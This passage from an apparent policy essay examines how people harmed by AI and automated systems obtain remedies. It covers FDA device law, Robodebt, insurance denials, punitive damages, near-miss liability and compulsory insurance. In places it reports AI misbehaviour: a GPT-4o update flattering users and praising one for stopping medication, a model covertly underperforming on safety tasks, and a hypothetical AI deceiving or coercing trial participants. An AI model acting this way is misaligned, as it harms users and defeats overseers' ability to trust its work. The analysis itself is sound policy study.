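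In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), by contrast, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the FDA's premarket approval of a device blocked a patient's claims under state law. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during an operation, after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Premarket approval meant that Medtronic had to make the catheter almost exactly as the FDA had approved it. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's own requirements, but they can't ask a jury to find that an approved design wasn't safe enough.

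For now, *Riegel* affects few users of AI devices, because only two of Windecker's 903 devices had premarket approval. Its effect on the 22 De Novo devices is less clear, since the FDA sets specific rules for them and a manufacturer could argue that these displace state law. If the FDA sent riskier AI devices through premarket approval, patients would gain a stricter check before sale but lose most of their power to sue afterwards. This exchange would be reasonable only if the FDA missed very few faults, because the probability that the provider pays for a missed fault would be close to zero.

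### Recalling a general AI model

A company doesn't need a regulator's permission to withdraw a chatbot. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. People posted examples online, including one in which it praised a user for stopping their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

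OpenAI's explanation resembled a manufacturer's report on the cause of a recall. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Tests before release and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

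OpenAI's rollback of the flattering model was much faster than most device recalls. Hundreds of millions of people got the older model back without having to install anything or understand how the model was trained. But it worked because the fault was easy to see and mock. Flattery that showed up only in long private conversations might have lasted much longer. OpenAI also decided by itself what counted as a fault and when it was fixed, and no regulator classified the danger or checked the repair. People who had acted on the model's advice got no individual remedy.

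Restoring an earlier version also fixes only the problems that the update caused. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, died two weeks before the update, so the rollback didn't address anything they allege about ChatGPT's part in his death. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't take back the copies.

A medical device has a stated purpose, so people can judge whether it is failing. A general model has thousands of uses, and a change that improves one can make another worse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed its warmth that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Even a device with a clear purpose can work at one site and fail at another. At an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI, Thomas Radman questioned whether poor results at one site should lead to a full recall. Another participant,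 Keith Dreyer, suggested that the FDA could give some responsibility to the organisations that use the device.

### Generative AI as a medical device

The FDA took up these problems in August 2026 in a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA describes the paper as an early request for views that sets no policy. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA accepts that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test in the traditional way.

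Law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) outlines the FDA's possible approach. The agency would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It is considering whether devices for patients are riskier than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer, though biased AI can mislead clinicians too. Before sale, a device might have to pass tests modelled on how doctors qualify. It might also run in "shadow" mode, processing real cases without affecting care.

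The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might have to repeat their tests regularly, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance. In the chest-scan example, such monitoring would reveal the rise from 200 misses to 400 even if nobody complained.

But the first patients to use a device would face the extra uncertainty, and recalls of AI devices already cluster in the first year. Monitoring would protect these patients less than later ones. They would have a stronger claim to compensation than most patients, since they would be taking part in something close to a test. If the device had premarket approval, *Riegel* could block their lawsuits even though the FDA had approved it on weaker evidence than usual. The FDA has said that the paper doesn't address whether its ideas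 would need new legal powers.

Repair is also harder when a device is built on another company's model. If OpenAI or a rival changes the model, a hospital's chatbot may behave differently even though its manufacturer has done nothing. An update like GPT-4o's could spread a fault to hundreds of devices at once. Withdrawing the update could fix them all, or it could disrupt those whose makers had adjusted to it. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information that device makers could then refer to in their applications.

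The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association was among those that sent the FDA recommendations in October.

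These groups have an obvious interest in the answer, but their argument is good. No single hospital could have spotted the chest-scan fault, and a manufacturer that pays for its failures has a reason to look for them. But the manufacturer can't find them alone, because the hospitals hold the follow-up records that show which patients turned out to have cancer. If hospitals had no responsibility for these failures, they would have little reason to spend staff time sending those records. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. It would be useful to make them report confirmed errors by AI devices as well, whether or not anyone was hurt.

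## How many harmed people reach a remedy?

A recall can protect patients who never noticed a fault, but most other remedies go only to people who ask for them, and few do. In the United States, appeals in 2024 reversed about 9% of one kind of health insurance denial and about 0.1% of another. Scandals in Australia and the Netherlands show that even when people complain and win, the same thing can still happen to others.

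### From harm to payment

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) gives the standard account of how an injury becomes a legal dispute. First a person realises that an experience has harmed her (naming). Then she holds someone responsible and believes that something could be done about it (blaming). Finally she asks that person or organisation for a remedy (claiming). In one of the paper's examples, shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they stopped seeing this as normal.

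Felstiner and colleagues argue that most cases drop out at the early stages, so only a small fraction of the injuries that could have reached court do. The missing cases are hard to count because shipyard workers, for example, may notice a breathing problem only when a researcher asks about it. Researchers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by using documents. Felstiner and colleagues suggest reading loan contracts to find house buyers with unfair loans. Similarly, an auditor of an AI system could compare the scoring firm's files with the original debt records to count people in the courier's position without asking them.

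The courier, who doesn't know that her refusal was a mistake, hasn't reached even the first stage. To end with a payment, her case would also have to pass two stages after claiming, in which someone decides in her favour and the provider pays. The payment probability p is the product of the rates at all these stages. Take the British lender that could prevent 200 wrongful refusals a year, each costing an applicant £500, with a data check that costs £30,000:

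| Stage | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | | 200 |
| Notice that something went wrong | 30% | 60 |
| Work out whom to blame, and complain | 20% | 12 |
| Win and receive the money | 50% | 6 |

Here p is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.03. The lender pays out £3,000, a tenth of what the check costs, so it doesn't buy the check. If all 12 complaints went to the Financial Ombudsman Service, case fees of £650 each would bring the total to £10,800, still far less than the check costs.

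Since p is a product, it can't exceed the lowest rate in the chain. If the ombudsman upheld every complaint, p would rise only to 0.06. If everyone who noticed the mistake complained and won, p would be 0.3, the point at which compensation alone just covers the cost of the check. Improving how the ombudsman handles complaints can't help the 140 people who never suspect a mistake.

The rates also affect each other. People with strong cases are probably more likely to complain, so a campaign that doubled the number of complaints might lower the share that succeed. Felstiner and colleagues also suspected that free courts and legal aid could increase inequality, because they help people who have already turned an injury into a dispute, and those people may be better off to begin with.

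### Noticing the harm and finding who caused it

People can't suspect a system they have never heard of. Pittsburgh police began using a crime-prediction algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. Even people who see the effects of a system may not connect them with it. Ombudsman Metropool Amsterdam writes in its *Letter of Concern* (2026) that citizens rarely complain about digitalisation as such, but rather about repeated checks or wrong chatbot answers that the government doesn't correct.

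The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in September 2026, after a year-long inquiry. According to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), people often don't know that AI is affecting them, and the systems are too opaque for anyone to be clear why they produced a result. Its examples of harm include systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good cause. Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them, and the committee concluded that some people will be harmed and unable to get redress.

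The committee also objected that large AI developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and less ability to prevent harm. So p can be high for one provider and zero for another. If the bank compensated the courier but its contract stopped it from recovering the money from the scoring firm, the firm would lose nothing.

The committee wants the government to introduce an AI bill and set up a new regulator with strong sanctions. Such a regulator could make providers more careful even if nobody complained, but it would help the courier only if it could also order a remedy for her.

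### Giving up at the chatbot

People who know whom to blame still have to reach someone who can help. Twenty-eight Belgian ombudsman services jointly warned in October 2026 that rigid web forms and chatbots lead people to give up on their rights, according to The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026). Luc Tuerlinckx, the telecoms ombudsman, said callers regularly get stuck in an endless AI loop without reaching a human. Cynthia Van der Linden, who chairs the consumer ombudsman service, said people who manage to find a phone number often end up back at the same web form. David Baele, the federal ombudsman, said this also happens to educated people who are good with computers.

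The 28 services received over 117,000 questions and complaints last year, nearly 10,000 more than the year before. These figures don't show how many people gave up, because they leave out anyone who did so before contacting an ombudsman. A poll of more than 10,000 people by the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond comes closer to measuring this. Seven in ten of those who had used a customer service chatbot got no answer to their question, and many then found it hard or impossible to reach an employee, according to Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026). Not all of these people had a complaint, but those who did would have met the same obstacle.

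A provider can profit when customers give up on their complaints. Each complaint that reaches the ombudsman costs the lender an average of £900, so a chatbot that led half of its 12 complainants to give up would save it £5,400 a year, on top of any savings on staff. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it. If managers judge the chatbot by how many conversations end without a transfer to an employee, a customer who gives up counts as a success.

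Chatbots also help people complain. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, rose by 54% in 2025 to nearly 3,500, and her office said that AI chatbots were directing more people to it (The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). However, a general chatbot's directions don't help if the company's own chatbot blocks the complaint. Since the start of 2026, Belgium's federal departments have had to offer contact by telephone, by post and at a counter. Most of the complaints to the 28 services, about 71,000, concerned consumer matters such as telecoms, banking and energy.

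### Denied health insurance claims

American health insurance provides some of the best data on the later stages, because the government requires many insurers to report how often they deny care and how many people appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed two sets of these reports for 2024.

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Its figures are for claims for care that patients had already received. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers decisions that insurers make before treatment about whether to cover it. These decisions are for the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance.

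| | Marketplace claims | Medicare Advantage prior authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 85 million (19% of claims) | 4.1 million (7.7% of requests) |
| Share of denials that people appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least partly | 34% | 80.7% |
| Share of all denials that appeals reversed | 0.1% | 9.3% |

The marketplace figures cover claims from doctors and hospitals in the insurer's network, and they are slightly uncertain. KFF reports that 66% of appeals failed, but its totals give 63%, and the data leave out insurers' counts of fewer than ten. Either way, appeals reversed only about one marketplace denial in 900.

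Many of those denials harmed nobody. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and 13% were that the plan didn't cover the service. Only 5% were that the care wasn't medically necessary, and another 36% were "other". Nobody knows how many of the 85 million denials were wrong, so the 0.1% is not an estimate of p.

The Medicare Advantage figures allow a better guess. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 of those appeals. Nobody challenged the other 3.6 million or so denials. People probably appeal the worst decisions, so the unchallenged denials were probably wrong less often. But if even 10.5% of them would have been reversed on appeal, appeals missed about as many reversible denials as they corrected. If a quarter of them would have been reversed, appeals corrected less than a third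 of all reversible denials.

An insurer that loses an appeal hasn't necessarily made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the right documents, though the patient still waits longer for treatment.

Many people don't know that they can take a dispute outside the insurance company. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40% of insured adults believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Marketplace customers took only about 4% of their failed appeals to an independent reviewer in 2024. Medicare Advantage patients don't have to know about this right, because their case goes to an independent reviewer automatically if the insurer upholds its denial.

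The automatic review may also change how insurers treat the first appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. The last two have no automatic review. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers may look at a denial more carefully when an outsider will review it next. The three programmes differ in many other ways, so the review may explain only part of the gap. Within Medicare Advantage, one large insurer reversed more than 90% of appealed denials and another reversed 40%.

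These newer figures don't include how many people appealed, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of denials were reversed. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals doesn't have to say whether it rejected them all or received none.

Even a successful appeal may do little to make an insurer careful, because the insurer usually has to pay only for the care it should have covered from the start. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 treatments that cost $1,000 each, and patients successfully appeal 20 of the refusals. The insurer pays $20,000 and saves $80,000, less the cost of handling the appeals. Each successful appeal would have to cost it $5,000 to remove the gain. The lender, by contrast, loses a good customer when it wrongly refuses one.

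### AI's part in the denials

None of these figures shows how many of the denials involved AI, because insurers don't have to report it. Surveys cover only whether insurers use AI at all. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states and found that 84% used AI or machine learning for at least one purpose.

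The reported share of insurers using AI depends heavily on the question asked. Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports from this survey that 68% of companies selling individual plans were using or exploring AI for approvals in prior authorisation. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) lists 29% for prior authorisation systems in production and 62% for systems that help decide claims. An AI system that only approves requests and passes the rest to a person would count in these figures even if it had never denied anyone care.

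Patients have filed class actions arguing that insurers used particular algorithms to deny claims without assessing each patient. These cases were still in court as of May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Some states now require a qualified person to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. But nearly all state laws on AI in coverage decisions concern medical judgements and don't necessarily apply to administrative denials. Medical necessity accounts for one denial reason in 20 in the marketplace data, so human review would not cover most of those denials.

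AI could also raise the number of appeals. KFF describes tools that draft an appeal letter from a patient's records, the plan's documents and medical guidelines. Four in five Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2024, so if such a tool led more of its members to appeal, many of them would probably get treated.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. A computer took a person's income for a year from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of that year. The scheme did not use AI in today's sense.

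Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half of the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Averaged over the year, her income is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the computer calculates that the government overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights. It sends her a bill for A$2,600, though she owes nothing. To clear the debt, people in her position had to prove what they had earned, often with payslips that were several years old.

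Many people who received a debt notice had no idea how the computer had calculated the amount and assumed that the government was right. The government demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people through these notices, and collected about A$750 million of it.

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average didn't prove that a person owed anything. He ruled the same way in several other cases that year. The government didn't appeal and went on using averages against everyone else. It could do so because the tribunal's rulings at that level decided only the case at hand, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so other people with the same kind of false debt couldn't learn that someone had already won.

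The national ombudsman also investigated. Its April 2017 report criticised how the government had communicated with people and how hard the system was to use, but didn't conclude that the scheme was unlawful. Ministers and officials then cited the report to defend the scheme. One of the two departments behind the scheme had held legal advice since 2014 that this use of averages didn't comply with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

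So the investigation may have done more harm than no investigation. An ombudsman who lacks the crucial document can still issue a report, and outsiders will take it as a sign that someone has checked. Anyone who trusted Robodebt more because of the report was misled in turn.

The courts ended the scheme. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, but the government reduced her debt to zero, and her case ended without a ruling. Deanna Amato's lawyers kept her case going after the government dropped her debt of about A$2,750, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that the debt was unlawful. Averaging stopped that month, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

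Once the government admitted the fault, the remedy reached nearly everyone. In 2020 it agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom didn't have to apply. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, which is less than A$300 each if divided equally among 400,000 people. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission revealed what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

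### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, even the courts failed people. For years the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay all of their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature. It used a self-learning risk model to help choose whom to check, and for some years the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

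Parents complained, and some went to court. But until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court accepted that parents who couldn't account for part of their childcare costs had to repay their entire childcare allowance. In August 2017 the Dutch ombudsman correctly found that the tax authority had treated a group of about 230 families unfairly, and recommended compensation. One of the authority's legal advisers had said much the same that spring. The first payments came more than two years after the ombudsman's recommendation. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

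Since then, every parent the government recognises as a victim has been entitled to at least €30,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them. The flat sum was quick to explain and spared parents from proving small losses. But parents who had lost more had to go through a further procedure, and many were still waiting in 2025, so those who suffered most have tended to wait longest for full compensation.

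### Paying people who don't complain

The simplest way to raise p is to pay people without waiting for a complaint. Since 2019, large British broadband companies have automatically paid customers about £10 a day when they take too long to repair a connection, under a voluntary scheme set up by the regulator Ofcom. This works because a company's own records show how long a repair took. The lender's records don't show which refusals were wrong, so nothing would trigger a payment. A provider that must pay for every mistake it finds also has a reason not to look for them, unless an outsider checks or it pays more for mistakes that others find.

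A group claim can settle many people's cases at once. If people have to sign up, only those who notice the harm can join, which would be at most 30% of the lender's victims. The Robodebt class action included everyone affected except those who opted out, so people who had never questioned their debts could still get compensation. Group claims are slow and the lawyers take a share, but they suit automated systems well, since a system that makes the same mistake thousands of times produces thousands of similar cases.

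Organisations can also complain on other people's behalf, and by comparing cases they can notice harms that each person took for bad luck. In Britain, approved consumer bodies can send a regulator a "super-complaint" about a whole market, and the regulator must respond within 90 days. The charity Citizens Advice used this procedure in 2005 against payment protection insurance, which banks had sold with loans to many people who could never have claimed on it. The banks later paid customers about £38 billion, mostly after 2011.

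Other bodies have less power. In September 2026 three international organisations, representing older people, disabled people and human rights groups, complained to the European Committee of Social Rights that Belgium was excluding people who can't use digital services. They drew on more than 300 testimonies from 50 Belgian organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaint filed against the Belgian government over digital exclusion* (2026). A ruling wouldn't bind Belgium, but it would add to the political pressure.

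The most effective fix would be a duty to correct every similar case once one person has exposed a fault. Suppose the scoring firm has attached strangers' debts to 60 people's files, and each person has a 3% chance of being compensated. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. If that success obliged the firm to find and compensate the other 59, p would rise from 0.03 to 0.84. With only twelve people affected by the same fault, p would still rise just above the 0.3 that the lender needs before it buys the check.

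The duty would do nothing for a mistake that affects only one person. It would also do little about a model that marks down a whole district, because hardly anyone would notice, so the 3% would be closer to zero.

Parts of such a duty already exist. British financial firms must look for the root causes of complaints, and under their regulator's guidance they should consider helping affected customers who haven't complained. The regulator can also order a whole industry to review past cases and pay compensation, as it proposed in 2025 for car loan commission. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that the government systematically identify significant tribunal rulings and that the tribunal publish them.

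It is hard to decide what should trigger the duty. If it begins only when a court or ombudsman rules against the provider, a firm with 60 faulty files can avoid a £30,000 bill by quietly settling with the first complainant for a few thousand pounds, much as the Australian government avoided a ruling by dropping Masterton's debt. It would be safer for the duty to begin when the provider learns of the fault, including from a complaint it settles, and for the provider to be penalised if it hides what it found.

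## Which harms can no remedy repair?

A duty to correct every similar case would help many more people, but it assumes that a remedy can repair the harm once somebody finds it. That assumption fails for irreversible harm to a person, harm spread thinly over many people, harm that nobody notices, and harm larger than the provider can pay for. In some of these cases, the prospect of paying can still make a provider careful, even though payment doesn't restore what the victims lost.

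### Irreversible harm

If chest-scan software misses a tumour, compensation can cover the patient's medical bills, but it can't cure a cancer that has spread. If she dies, her relatives can sue, which gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful. The money can't help her by then, so recourse can protect her only by making the mistake less likely.

Courts also tend to undervalue a death. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, an American law professor, points out that awards for death leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. US regulators use about $10 million per life when they assess safety rules. If courts awarded $4 million for a death, a manufacturer that paid for every death it caused would spend no more than $4 million to prevent one.

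### Harm spread thinly

Suppose an AI shopping assistant steers 10 million people towards slightly more expensive products, and each loses €2 a year. The total loss is €20 million a year, but hardly anyone will complain about €2. If one company is clearly responsible, a group claim or a regulator can still make the company pay.

Harms are harder to remedy when many companies each contribute a little. Weil argues that a petrol tax makes drivers pay for pollution more easily than lawsuits by everyone who breathed the fumes would. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of American newsrooms, which closed partly because of online advertising and social media algorithms. Readers barely noticed what they were losing, and it isn't clear whom they could have sued. A tax doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but somebody has to estimate the harm, and the money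 doesn't go to the victims.

### Harm that nobody notices

When an injurer is unlikely to pay, courts could make up for it by awarding punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily do this if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Their rule is to multiply the loss by 1/p, where p is the probability that the injurer pays.

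The British lender's victims have a 3% chance of being paid, so each successful complainant would get £500 ÷ 0.03, or about £16,700, instead of £500. Paying the six who succeed would cost the lender £100,000, which equals the harm to all 200 victims, so the lender would buy the £30,000 data check.

But the court has to know p. If it assumed 20% instead of 3%, it would award £2,500 each, and the lender would pay only £15,000 and skip the check. An award of £16,700 would also attract many more complaints, valid and invalid, so p would change as soon as people heard about the awards. The US constitution is another obstacle. According to the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages focus on how reprehensible the conduct was and on the ratio of punitive to actual damages. A lender that made honest mistakes would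 have a strong case against paying 33 times the loss.

Multiplying damages to make up for undetected harms doesn't work when a harm is never detected. AI may make such cases more common. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. A customer who receives mediocre work usually has nothing better to compare it with. Somebody has to look for this kind of harm, for instance by having experts redo a sample of the work.

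### Harm larger than the provider can pay for

Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a trillion dollars of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million would be worth 20 times its cost to society, but buying it would leave the company $40 million worse off on average.

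Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court awards "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such people and firms take on too many risky activities and take too little care while doing them.

Multiplying the damages doesn't help here, because everyone would notice a trillion-dollar disaster, and a company that can't pay a trillion dollars can't pay a multiple of it. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize economists for treating injurers who can't pay and injurers who escape being caught as a single problem.

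Strict liability can also work less well here than a fault rule. Suppose a different safeguard costs $8 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the company's expected liability from $10 million to $5 million, so the company doesn't buy it. Under a fault rule, it saves the company the full $10 million if courts count it as reasonable care, so the company buys it. But the victims of a careful company then get nothing, and Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that carelessness will be extremely hard to prove against AI developers.

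Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion liability, that smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might by raising more money. On his mid-2025 figures, which are already out of date, none of them had a trillion dollars in net assets.

He also doubts that this is the industry's main problem. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $80 billion in cash for accidents, because they are racing for market share. If so, making companies able to pay won't be enough to make them careful.

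### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes to charge companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some people into joining, and they fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe to release, and was lucky to discover its mistake through a relatively small harm.

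Each successful claimant would receive punitive damages of

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, judged by what the developer should have known when it released the system.
- C_P is this claimant's own loss, and C_T is the total loss from the system that courts can compensate.
- E_P measures how far precautions against this claimant's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. E_A is the average of this across all the injuries.

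In the example, N is about $1 billion. If the system causes $50 million of ordinary harm, a patient who lost $500,000 suffered 1% of it and would get 1% of N, or $10 million, in punitive damages. If precautions against her kind of injury were only half as effective as average at preventing a catastrophe, she would get $5 million. The company would pay about $1 billion over all the cases, which it can afford, and the safeguard would be well worth its $50 million cost.

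Weil concedes that the proposal wouldn't work well if the people running AI companies expected few near misses. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would cause no smaller harm for anyone to sue over first. Companies might also prevent small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. The two E terms should remove the reward for preventing only the small failures, but they are very hard to estimate.

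N is also uncertain. If the patient's expert put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and the company's expert put it at 1 in a million, she would get either $10 million or $10,000, depending on which estimate the jury accepted. Weil replies that errors in individual cases are acceptable as long as juries don't lean one way, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. In an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, he adds that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of its size, which is true but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

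Damages for near misses can also exceed what the company has. If a developer created a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, Weil would charge it a millionth of the value of what would be lost. At $10 million for each of 8 billion people, that is $80 billion, eight times what the company in the example is worth. Going bankrupt over a modest lawsuit would still deter the company far more than a one-in-a-million chance of bankruptcy.

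American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants AI developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company couldn't train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it, and the insurer would have its own money at stake.

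In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are. If it can't, insurance can make companies less careful. He imagines an electric utility that has $200 million and runs a nuclear plant. Without insurance, it might pay for extra inspections to avoid losing everything, but with a $1 billion policy it might not bother. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about insurance requirements in general.

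The insurance available is also too small. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and Weil estimates half that. For a 1-in-1,000 risk, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $20 million. Including its own $10 million of expected liability, the company would bear $30 million, or 3% of the expected harm.

Meanwhile, insurers have been withdrawing cover for much smaller AI harms. In 2025, according to Trout, ordinary business policies probably covered most of these harms, because the policies didn't mention AI and American courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. But insurers were already adding exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing some for generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the United States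 had 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no state-licensed product to replace the lost cover. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes, and that most customers hadn't checked theirs.

Insurers haven't settled on a common approach to AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a split market where policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover while American ones focus on exclusions.

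These exclusions can make even a small business judgment proof, meaning unable to pay what a court awards. Suppose a builder with $200,000 in assets uses an AI tool that miscalculates the strength of a balcony, and the balcony collapses and causes $1 million in injuries. If the builder's insurance policy excludes AI, the builder can pay the victims at most a fifth of their losses.

For catastrophes, Trout proposes that governments require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for named disasters. The developers couldn't use a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. He expects this to produce a single specialist insurer, ideally one that the developers own together, which could afford to hire experts to study the risks. He thinks a broader requirement with around $100 million of cover would achieve little. His employer would have an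 interest in any such law, though it didn't pay for the research.

### A shared fund with a cap

American nuclear power has had a similar problem since the 1950s, because one accident could cost more than a plant's owner could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner must buy private insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor. Including the insurance and a 5% surcharge, the total is about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

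The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that supporters say the scheme gives victims assured compensation, perhaps faster than ordinary lawsuits would, while critics call it an unjustified subsidy. The cap was deliberate, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that it helped encourage private investment.

The scheme is better at compensating victims than at punishing carelessness. The owner whose reactor fails pays the same $158 million as owners who did nothing wrong, though it also loses the reactor. Safety depends on owners having a reason to watch each other, and on the private insurer, which sends engineers to inspect plants and sets premiums by what they find. Trout contrasts the scheme with the US oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. He argues that such funds do nothing to make companies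 careful and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would similarly make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what one company could pay, to give them a reason to monitor each other. But there are far fewer of these companies than there are reactors. If there were five, each would have to contribute over $3 billion to match the nuclear fund, and that fund would cover less than 2% of a trillion-dollar harm. The companies would also have to let rivals inspect their most valuable secrets. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". It is usually clear when a reactor has had an accident, but less clear whether a wave of AI-assisted fraud counts as an AI incident.

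The government could instead insure the risks that private insurers won't. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge each developer a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. In the example, the fee would be about $1 billion, payable whether or not a disaster happened. Like Weil's punitive damages, the fee would make the company face the whole risk, but it wouldn't require a near miss first.

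### Control before release

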